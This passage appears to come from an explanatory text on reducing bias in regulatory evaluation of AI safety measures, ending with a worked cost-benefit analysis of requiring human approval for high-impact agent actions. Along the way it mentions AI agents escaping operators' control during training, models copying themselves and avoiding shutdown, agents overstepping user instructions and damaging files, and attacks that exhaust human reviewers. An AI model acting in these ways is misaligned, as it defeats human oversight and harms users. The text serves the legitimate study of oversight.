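Registration may not have caused the drop. Every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain it. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. Kaplan and Irvin discuss both possibilities and make no causal claim. In their list of trials, 18 of the 25 later ones received their first funding before 2000, so many researchers probably registered their outcomes when the work was well under way.

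The drop remains if we count only the trials in the list that measured deaths or events such as heart attacks and strokes. Seven of 14 found a benefit before 2000, and one of 21 did afterwards. Easier outcomes in the early trials, such as weight loss or the width of an artery, would therefore not fully explain the drop.

Registration also achieves little if nobody compares the plan with the report. Ben Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their registered plans and found that 58 had left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so. And a regulator can choose the wrong outcome to register. If the researchers who tested encainide and flecainide had registered the suppression of extra heartbeats as their main outcome, the drugs would have passed.

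Before testing a chatbot filter, an AI regulator could record in a dated file how many attacks the testers will make, how long each may take, what counts as a dangerous answer and what success rate would lead her to require the filter. If she later has good reason to change the plan, for example because attackers discover a new method, she should date the change, explain it and report the result under both plans.

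### Separate the facts from the values

If a technical adviser estimates the probability that a measure works and a minister sets the decision threshold, the adviser can't hide a value judgement in the estimate, and the minister can't change the estimate to suit her policy.

Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman (1976) tried this in Denver, where the police wanted new ammunition that would stop an attacker more reliably. Opponents said it would cause terrible injuries, and each side had its own ballistics expert. Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers and residents how much weight to give to stopping power, severity of injury and danger to bystanders. Separately, they had experts rate 80 bullets on those three properties, without asking which bullet the police should use. When they combined the weights with the ratings, they found a bullet that would stop people more reliably than the existing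 one and injure them less severely. The city council accepted it.

Both sides had assumed that a bullet could stop people only by injuring them badly, and nobody had checked this assumption while the experts were arguing for whole policies. Denver is only one success, though, and the method worked there partly because there was a bullet that suited everybody.

Assessing a risk can never be completely separated from choosing what to do about it, as the disputed slides of rat livers showed. Trying to separate them can also leave experts answering questions that don't help the decision. In 1983 the US National Research Council advised federal agencies to keep the two jobs distinct but not to put them in separate organisations, because the people doing them need to talk to each other.

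The technical staff could report a probability of 0.34 that the chatbot filter works, with the range of estimates they consider reasonable. The minister would state publicly how much worse a false rejection would be than a false acceptance. Outsiders could then see whether they disagreed with the staff's probability or the minister's weighting of the two errors.

### Hide identities that don't matter

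An assessor who doesn't know who proposed a measure can't favour or punish the proposer. Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin (2017) tested the effect of hiding names at a computer science conference, where two reviewers of each paper could see the authors' names and two could not. The reviewers who saw the names were more favourable to papers by famous authors or from leading universities, and a paper from a leading company had roughly twice the odds of a good review.

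In a later experiment, Jürgen Huber and colleagues (2022) sent several hundred reviewers a finance paper by a Nobel laureate and a little-known younger researcher. Twenty-three percent of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name recommended rejection, compared with 48 percent of those who saw no name and 65 percent of those who saw only the younger researcher's name.

Masking a proposal's source fails when reviewers can guess it, which is often easy in AI because only a few companies build the largest models. Masking can also remove information reviewers need, such as a company's record of hiding failed tests.

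Forensic examiners can limit bias by recording what they see in a crime-scene fingerprint before looking at the suspect's. An AI assessor could similarly grade a trial's methods from a dossier without names, then learn who ran it and record any change to her grade with the reason. A colleague can check a reason such as "This laboratory misreported two earlier trials." If she lowers the grade and can't explain why, the name probably influenced her.

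### Imagine the opposite result

Once the results are in, the regulator has to grade evidence whose conclusion she may dislike. Trying to be fair doesn't seem to help. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston (1984) returned to the death penalty experiment on belief polarisation, again giving students with firm views one study on each side. They told some students to be as objective as a judge or juror and gave others no special instructions. Both groups gave higher ratings to the study they agreed with, and their views became more extreme.

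Another group of students had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have given the same rating if the study had reached the opposite result. They showed neither effect. The instruction probably helped because it gave them something specific to do, whereas people who already think they are fair have nothing to change when told to be fair.

The experiment tested students for a short time, so it can't show whether officials would still ask the question sincerely after reviewing fifty dossiers. The question also doesn't help someone who answers it dishonestly. An official can make a dishonest answer harder to give by grading the methods before she opens the results, when she doesn't yet know which grade would suit her.

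### When asking for reasons backfires

Requiring officials to justify their judgements sounds like a similar remedy, but it made some politicians more biased. The Danish researchers who tested city councillors on tables of numbers also asked some of them to write an argument for their answer, suitable for discussion with a person who disagreed. The table compared a public and a private provider of care for the elderly. One had satisfied 83 percent of its users and the other 75 percent. The researchers gave the same test to members of the public and estimated how often people at each extreme would pick the better provider:

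| Group | Numbers strongly contradicted their views | Numbers strongly supported their views |
|---|---|---|
| Councillors, no argument required | 57% | 92% |
| Councillors, argument required | 44% | 98% |
| Public, no argument required | 32% | 83% |
| Public, argument required | 47% | 81% |

The requirement widened the councillors' gap from 35 to 54 points. It seemed to narrow the public's, but that change fell just short of statistical significance. In a separate test, councillors who expected to write an argument spent 21 percent longer looking at the information. They seem to have used the extra time to defend what they already believed.

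Councillors with at least five years in office accounted for the whole effect, while those elected a year before the study showed none. One explanation is that politicians learn on the job to defend their positions because voters punish them for changing their minds. The study was not designed to test this explanation, so it is tentative. Civil servants may respond more like the public.

The wording probably mattered too, since people were asked what they would emphasise to persuade an opponent. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock (1999) reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that having to explain themselves helps people mainly when they learn of it before forming a view, don't know what their audience thinks, and expect questions about how they reached their answer. An agency should therefore ask an assessor to describe her method before she has a conclusion to defend. Asking her afterwards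 to "defend the decision" is closer to what the councillors had to do.

### Combine experts' estimates

Agencies usually consult several experts and either average their answers or trust the most senior. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who prove accurate. Each expert answers the agency's questions, as well as questions from the field whose answers the organisers know or will soon know. For every question she gives a low, a middle and a high value, chosen so that she thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the truth is below the low value and a 5 percent chance that it is above the high one.

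If she judges her uncertainty well, the truth should fall into the four ranges between and beyond her values 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the time. Let p be these expected shares and s the shares that actually occurred. Cooke measures the mismatch like this:

mismatch = Σ s × ln(s/p)

Her calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. For N questions, a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom gives an approximate answer when applied to 2N × mismatch. Her weight is then:

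weight = calibration × information

The information score rewards narrow ranges, because an expert could otherwise score well by making every range enormous. Experts whose calibration is below a chosen minimum get no weight. Here are two invented experts who each answered ten questions:

| | Truth below low value | Between low and middle | Between middle and high | Above high value | Calibration |
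|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Ana | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Ben | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.014 |

Ben's ranges missed the true value half the time. Even if they were narrow enough to give him twice Ana's information score, he would get only about 4 percent of the combined weight.

Colson and Cooke (2017) tested the method on 33 studies, using some of the questions to weight experts by accuracy and the rest to check those weights. Weighting by accuracy usually beat a plain average. Clemen (2008) had found no clear advantage in an earlier set of studies, so the gain may be modest. The method also needs suitable test questions. An AI agency could ask experts to predict what share of 500 unpublished attacks will get past a filter next month, but an expert who predicts this accurately may know little about disasters that have never happened.

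Discussion is an easier way to combine opinions, and it helps with some problems more than others. After testing aid officials, Banuri and colleagues tested 81 participants at a retreat for British government economists. Each participant answered alone in the morning, and in the afternoon 39 pairs discussed the same questions and answered together. Accuracy on the minimum wage table rose by 12 percent. The researchers acknowledge that practice could explain the improvement, since everyone had seen the question before.

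In the morning, economists who read the disease question in terms of deaths were 17 percent more likely to choose the gamble than those who read it in terms of lives saved, and discussing it in pairs did not narrow the gap. Banuri and colleagues suggest that a question about a table of numbers has a right answer, which a partner recognises once someone explains it. The disease question had no right answer, and both members of a pair had read the same wording, so neither could point out its effect to the other. An agency could pair assessors who have read different wordings of the same figures.

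### When experts still disagree

Sometimes careful discussion leaves experts as far apart as before. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, tested this by bringing together 22 people from two camps. The concerned camp, made up of experts, gave a median 20 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly drastic collapse by 2100. The sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" (people with excellent records of predicting world events), gave a median of 0.12 percent.

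The participants spent weeks explaining their reasoning to each other and looking for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. Neither camp moved much towards the other. One of the best questions they found was whether an outside evaluator would conclude that advanced AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap between the camps.

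By Bayes' rule, a sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200 to reach the concerned camp's estimate. The two camps agreed on much of what would happen by 2030, so they could expect few events before then to favour one view that strongly. They disagreed more about how quickly the world can change and how much proof an extraordinary claim needs. The project therefore didn't settle the disagreement, but it made a simple misunderstanding a less likely explanation.

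A regulator could report both estimates and look for measures that are worth their cost under either, such as incident reporting. For the remaining measures, she has to say which estimate she relied on. She can't fix the problem by averaging, because the result depends on the formula she chooses. The ordinary average of the two medians is about 10 percent, but the geometric mean of their odds gives less than 2 percent.

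### Appoint a red team

The Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2026) describes red teaming as the independent use of structured, creative and critical thinking to help someone make a better decision. AI companies mostly use the term for people who attack a model to find its weaknesses. A regulator's red team challenges the regulator's own reasoning, including her choice of risks and her standard of proof.

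If a regulator asks a group to challenge her evaluation of a safety measure, its members should really disagree with her. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) compared groups that contained a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone played devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter prompted more original thinking. People who faced the role-player mostly thought of further reasons for their original view, perhaps because nobody had to take the objections seriously.

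In July 2024 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which had found serious failures in pandemic preparation, recommended red teams for all four UK governments. According to its *Inquiry Recommendations*, the teams should be drawn from outside the government and the Civil Service, and should challenge the principles, evidence, policies and advice behind emergency planning.

The UK government agreed that red teams are effective, but Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* called ministers "non-committal" about bringing in outsiders. The government's *Module 1 Implementation Update* (2025) announced a red-teaming trial for that autumn and a wider service, run by the Government Office for Science, by autumn 2026. In June 2026 the minister James Frith told MPs that the office had a dedicated red-teaming capability (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness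 for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026). According to the Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026) update, Scotland was still working with the UK government to develop its own.

In July 2026 the UK government (2026) reported that a red team had, for the first time, examined its National Capabilities Assessment, covering all 23 of the country's emergency response capabilities. The government said it was acting on the findings, but did not say whether any of the team's members came from outside. This is real progress on part of the recommendation. However, the assessment measures how ready the country is for a given set of worst-case scenarios. Before Covid, the worst-case pandemic scenario was based on influenza, and a team that tested only the preparations for influenza could have approved them all without asking whether the next pandemic would be something else.

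The government also turned down the inquiry's proposal for a permanent independent body. Instead, it chose expert panels, each with a chair from outside government, to question officials and publish recommendations. It ran a trial in December 2025 and had planned for the panels to start work in April 2026, but in July it was still preparing to launch the full programme.

An AI regulator should bring in her red team before drafting a conclusion, since the International Monetary Fund's internal critics had little influence when they commented late. She should also have to answer the team's objections in writing. If the team never changes a decision, an auditor can read those answers to find out whether her decisions are very good or nobody is listening to the team.

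### Set a review date and a condition for reversal

A regulator who has made a decision about a safety measure will tend to see later evidence as confirming it. She can limit this by writing down, on the day she decides, when she will review the decision and what result would change her mind.

The right interval depends on the measure. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that governments reassess their emergency strategy at least every three years. It also recommended that emergency regulations ministers bring in before Parliament has approved them have an expiry date, typically within two months. An expiry date puts the burden of proof on the people who want to keep the rule. That suits a rule that restricts people's freedom, but an expiry date could also remove a good safeguard merely because nobody had time to renew it.

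Renewal can also become a formality. The US Congress set many of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire in 2005, then made most of them permanent. Regulators would find a specific condition for reversing a decision harder to ignore than an expiry date.

Suppose a regulator approves a filter because it lets through 5 percent of attacks. Testers try 100 new attacks each month, and she will withdraw her approval if ten or more succeed. If the true rate is still 5 percent, each month's test has about a 3 percent chance of raising a false alarm, and the chance of at least one in a year is about 29 percent. If she instead withdraws approval only after two months in a row with ten or more successful attacks, the chance of a false alarm during the year falls below 1 percent. If the true rate rose to 15 percent, she would still have about an 89 percent chance of noticing within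 two months.

A regulator who sets a condition for withdrawing a chatbot's safety filter also has to plan for what follows. If the company may keep selling the chatbot with no filter, removing a weak one makes people less safe, so the condition should trigger a replacement or a limit on the chatbot's use.

### Make developers argue for safety

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British offshore oil companies have had to write them since the early 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. A company starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each.

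For an AI agent, the main claim might be that it won't break into outside computers during testing. *Safety Cases* (Joshua Clymer and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to support such a claim. A developer can argue that the model can't do the harm, that its controls would stop it if it tried, or that it wouldn't try. Each argument rests on assumptions the developer has to state. The first, for example, needs the assumptions that Barnett and Thiergart set out.

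Safety cases move the work of finding a company's unstated assumptions from the regulator to the company. A missing assumption is a gap in the company's argument, and the company doesn't get approval until it fills the gap. The format also makes weak arguments easier to see. If the main claim needs five independent assumptions and each is 95 percent likely to be true, there is only a 77 percent chance that all five are true.

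A developer's background commitments can shape its whole safety case. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because the type had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork and missed serious fire hazards.

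The engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. A regulator could require a second team to argue that the system is unsafe, and pay that team from a levy on developers so that its income doesn't depend on the company it criticises. Researchers have little direct evidence of how much safety cases reduce accidents, because industries usually adopt them along with many other changes after a disaster.

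### Put outside evaluators inside the companies

A regulator who reads a safety case still depends on what the developer chose to include. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators in its operations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Evaluators inside a company could watch a model during training, when the 2026 escapes began, and see the failed tests as well as the successful ones.

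When they signed the White House accord, both companies also promised to hire outside auditors, but an auditor who checks internal controls may see much less than an evaluator who works beside the engineers. The pledges to embed evaluators will be easier to judge once the companies disclose who chooses the evaluators, who pays them, what they may see, and whether they can publish a finding the company dislikes.

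American bank supervisors have long stationed examiners inside the largest banks. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its examiners had missed so much. In his 2009 report, he described them as too deferential to the banks, and one person he interviewed had seen the capture set in within three weeks. An evaluator embedded at an AI company would also spend her days with the people she evaluates, and as Kwak's account of cultural capture predicts, she may begin to see herself as one of them. Regular rotation would help, as would a second evaluator outside the company who reads her findings and doesn't know the staff.

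### What a small agency can do in two weeks

Suppose three officials have ten working days to decide whether to require a filter. They don't have time to test experts with Cooke's method or set up a permanent red team, but they can spend the first morning writing a single page that states the outcome, the threshold and the result that would make them reverse the decision. They can't do this properly once they have seen the results.

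A colleague outside the team can remove the company's name from the dossier while the officials write their evaluation. Each official then grades the trial's methods independently, before seeing the results or hearing what the others think, and asks whether they would give the same grade if the trial had found the opposite. If the officials discuss their grades only after writing them down, the most senior official can't set everyone else's opinion.

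Three regulators with ten days for an evaluation can replace the red team with a call, lasting one afternoon, to a knowledgeable person who opposes the decision they are leaning towards. They can also ask the developer for a short safety case that lists its assumptions. They won't have time to check every assumption, so they should check the two or three that would change the decision if false.

In an emergency, officials may have to decide within hours, with no trial results to assess. The review date then matters most. With a review fixed for a month or two into the Covid pandemic, for example, health officials would have had to compare the case for cleaning surfaces with the case for opening windows.

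## A worked evaluation of a human-approval rule for AI agents

Suppose a regulator is considering whether to require by law that a person approve each high-impact action by an AI agent, such as paying a supplier, deleting a database or sending files outside the company. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes how major agent platforms already pause before consequential actions and continue only after a person has recorded a decision.

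She wants the rule to reduce everyday damage, such as leaked files and misdirected payments. The numbers in this example are invented, except those from a named source. Each month agents take 10,000 high-impact actions, of which 20 are harmful and cost $50,000 each. A review costs $30. Reviewers wrongly block 1 percent of harmless actions, which costs $200 each time.

### The catch rate at which the rule pays

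The regulator will count the rule as a success if it prevents more harm than it costs:

cost of reviews = 10,000 × $30 = $300,000

cost of wrong blocks = 0.01 × 9,980 × $200 ≈ $20,000

harm without the rule = 20 × $50,000 = $1,000,000

catch rate needed = $320,000/$1,000,000 = 32%

The rule is therefore worth adopting if reviewers catch at least 32 percent of harmful actions. She can calculate this threshold before the trial, like the one for the chatbot filter, but it depends on how common harmful actions are. With 10 harmful actions a month instead of 20, reviewers would have to catch 64 percent.

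### Three regulators who skip the calculation

One regulator counts having a human involved as success, so she records full compliance when companies tell her that a person approved every high-impact action. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) shows why approval alone isn't enough. Its 36 participants ran tests and inspected the output of AI agents, but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed flat from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially.

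A regulator who puts innovation first might count only delay. If each review takes half an hour, the rule adds 5,000 hours of waiting a month. That delay matters, and the $30 should account for it, but a regulator who counts nothing else would reject the rule even if reviewers caught every harmful action.

Another regulator thinks only about an agent that escapes its operators' control and causes a catastrophe. He rejects the rule because such an agent wouldn't ask for permission. He is right about the agent, but nobody proposed the rule to stop escapes, so its failure to stop them isn't a reason to reject it.

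| Harmful actions caught | Net effect per month | Counts human presence | Counts only delay | Counts only catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −$270,000 | Adopts | Rejects | Rejects |
| 45% | +$130,000 | Adopts | Rejects | Rejects |
| 90% | +$580,000 | Adopts | Rejects | Rejects |

No trial of the reviewers could change any of these decisions, because none of the three regulators uses the catch rate.

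### A trial with 100 planted actions

The regulator who did the calculation plans to plant 100 harmful actions among the reviewers' ordinary work, with software that discards any they approve. She sets her decision rule before the trial starts. If reviewers catch 42 or more, she will adopt the human-approval rule, because 42 is the lowest result whose 95 percent interval lies entirely above the bar. If they catch 20 or fewer, she will reject it. If the result falls in between, she will run a second trial.

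This is a strict standard, since by her best estimate the rule would already be worth adopting after a result of 38. She accepts the delay of a second trial because companies would need about 30 full-time reviewers, and they couldn't easily undo the hiring. Another regulator could reasonably adopt the rule at 33, provided he said so in advance.

Reviewers catch 45 of the 100:

standard error = √(0.45 × 0.55/100) = 0.050

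95% interval = 0.45 ± 1.96 × 0.050 = 0.35 to 0.55

The whole interval is above 32 percent. At a catch rate of 45 percent, the rule prevents $450,000 of harm a month and costs $320,000. At 35 percent, it still prevents about $30,000 more harm a month than it costs.

The formula treats the 100 answers as independent. If only ten reviewers took part and each saw ten planted actions, one careless reviewer could miss several. Even a correlation of 0.1 between the same reviewer's answers would widen the interval to 31.6 to 58.4 percent, with its lower end just below the bar. She should therefore spread the planted actions over as many reviewers as she can.

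### How much a harm matters

Two officials accept the result of the trial but disagree about the rule. One counts only what a company spends on repairs and values a harm at $20,000. The other also counts the distress of people whose records leaked and values the same harm at $200,000.

| Value of one harm | Catch rate needed | Net effect per month at 45% |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 80% | −$140,000 |
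| $36,000 | 44% | About zero |
| $50,000 | 32% | +$130,000 |
| $200,000 | 8% | +$1,480,000 |

At a 45 percent catch rate, the rule's benefits exceed its costs if preventing a harm is worth more than about $36,000. Given the trial's uncertainty, this threshold could be anywhere from $29,000 to $46,000.

Before the trial, these officials could have argued about whether reviewers are effective. Now the one who opposes the rule has to say publicly that preventing a harm is worth less than about $36,000, and people can ask him why. Part of the answer is factual, because insurance claims would show what repairs cost. But no trial can determine how much a patient's distress should count, or whether a loss to someone who never chose to use the agent matters more than an equal cost to the company that profits from it.

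### Published figures

The regulator can replace some of her invented figures with published ones. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers each to approve or refuse 12 requests from an AI agent. Half the requests broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent had copied the raw invoices into the file it was asking to send. Some volunteers saw a conventional prompt that briefly described the next step. Others saw a "ledger" that repeated the user's instructions and showed how earlier steps had led to the request.

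In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 34 people without a software background approve or refuse each of 18 actions in an agent's simulated day. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for.

Both studies measured time instead of money, so the table assumes that a reviewer costs $60 an hour. It keeps the example's 10,000 actions, 20 harms and other costs.

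| Source of the figures | Harmful actions caught | Harmless actions blocked | Time per review | Cost per month | Catch rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 45% | 1% | 30 minutes | $320,000 | 32% |
| Conventional prompt | 45% | 8.3% | 16 seconds | $169,000 | 17% |
| Ledger | 76% | 14.2% | 33 seconds | $288,000 | 29% |
| Simulated day | 60% | 5.9% | 8 seconds | $119,000 | 12% |

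The rule's benefits exceed its costs in every row, but for different reasons. In the studies, the reviews cost almost nothing, and nearly all the expense came from blocking harmless actions. The regulator's 1 percent may therefore be too low. Her $30 may be too high, although a professional checking a large bank transfer will probably need longer than a volunteer judging a simulated email.

Borrowing the catch rates is riskier, because between 39 and 50 percent of the actions in these studies were unsafe or unrequested, compared with 0.2 percent in the example. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test closer to the example. In it, 1,053 paid testers worked with the company's programming agent, and each at some point saw one clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary request. Only 143, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent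 of such commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

With a catch rate of 13.6 percent, the rule in the example would lose $184,000 a month. Quicker reviews could make it worthwhile. Users of Anthropic's agent refuse 3 percent of all its permission requests. If reviewers wrongly blocked 3 percent of harmless actions and spent 16 seconds on each review, the rule would break even at a catch rate of about 6 percent. It would then produce a net gain at 13.6 percent, but still a net loss at 5 percent.

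The company published these results to promote an automated check that replaces human approval, and the testers were not risking their own projects. The check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. People caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 89.6 percent. If an automated check were already in use, the regulator would therefore need to know how many additional harms human approval would prevent and how often the check blocks harmless actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems.

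### What the trial misses

People miss more targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual searches, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of bags. When targets became rarer, people became more inclined to answer that nothing was there, although they did not reliably become worse at telling targets from other objects. Professionals showed no reliable advantage. Publication bias may have exaggerated the effect, and few of the studies used targets as rare as the harmful actions in the example. But *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* (Association for Psychological Science) describes an airport security game in which players found 92 percent of items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time and only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15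 percent of the time.

The trial could hide this problem by making harmful actions more common. If the regulator planted all 100 actions in one month, reviewers would see about six times as many harmful actions as usual. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that planted targets helped people find real ones, mainly when the two looked alike. The regulator could spread the trial over five months and then keep planting 20 actions a month permanently, so that reviewers always work under the conditions of the trial.

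Airports already do something similar by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Under EU rules, many airports retrain screeners who miss too many of these images. However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planted cases did not improve detection compared with having two people read each scan. In the example, adding an equally good and independent second reviewer would catch about five more harmful actions a month, a benefit worth $250,000, but would cost about $316,000.

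Planted actions may also be easier to spot than real ones. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88 percent of the planted images. But screeners judged that 34 percent of the images had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. ABC News reported that US screeners failed 67 of 70 tests in which undercover testers carried mock weapons and explosives through checkpoints. These testers were trying to get past the whole checkpoint, including the pat-downs, so the realism of the images can't explain all of the difference.

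If 34 of the regulator's 100 planted actions were obvious fakes and reviewers caught all of them, they caught only 11 of the 66 realistic ones, or 17 percent, which is well below the bar. She should have outsiders design the planted actions and include harms that build up over several steps, like the invoices copied into the auditor's file. Attackers will also adapt. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, Google DeepMind expects attacks that tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries.

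Reviewing fewer actions might work better. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, which some did to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In the computer model in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), safety was highest when a reviewer who tires saw only some of the risky actions. Suppose a simple filter could select 2,000 of the 10,000 actions, including 16 of the 20 harmful ones. Reviewing only those 2,000 would cost about $64,000 a month and, at a 45 percent catch rate, produce a net gain of $296,000, more than twice the full rule's.

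The trial also can't measure the risk of a rare catastrophe, which could outweigh everything else. A one in 1,000 chance each month of a $2 billion disaster has an expected cost of $2 million a month, twice that of all the ordinary harms. The regulator would learn almost nothing from a year without a disaster, because the chance of such a year is about 99 percent anyway. If companies relaxed their other safeguards because a person now approves each action, and the monthly chance rose to 1.1 in 1,000, the extra $200,000 a month in expected harm would exceed the rule's whole gain.

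### The written decision

The regulator adopts the rule, because the result met the criterion she had set, but she doubts that reviewers will do as well with real harms. She therefore plans to check the catch rate every six months, using 120 planted actions. If reviewers still catch 45 percent, there is less than a 1 percent chance that they will catch fewer than 39 in a given six months. If their catch rate has fallen to 25 percent, there is about a 96 percent chance that they will. Her decision reads:

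> A person must approve each high-impact action by an AI agent. In a five-month trial, reviewers caught 45 of 100 planted harmful actions, above the 42 the agency had required. The agency values a harm at $50,000. Anyone who accepts the other figures but values a harm below about $36,000 should oppose this rule. The agency assumes that 20 in 10,000 actions are harmful, that a review costs $30, that reviewers wrongly block 1 percent of harmless actions, that they catch real harms as often as planted ones, and that no automated check already stops most of these harms. The trial tested only how often reviewers catch planted actions. The agency does not expect this rule to stop an agent that evades its operators, so companies must keep every safeguard they already have against that. An outside team will design 20 new planted actions each month. The agency will reconsider the rule if reviewers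 catch fewer than 39 of the 120 planted in six months, if they wrongly block more than 7 percent of harmless actions, or if real harmful actions fall below 15 a month. It will also test a narrower rule within the year. Human approval will remain compulsory until the agency decides what should replace it.
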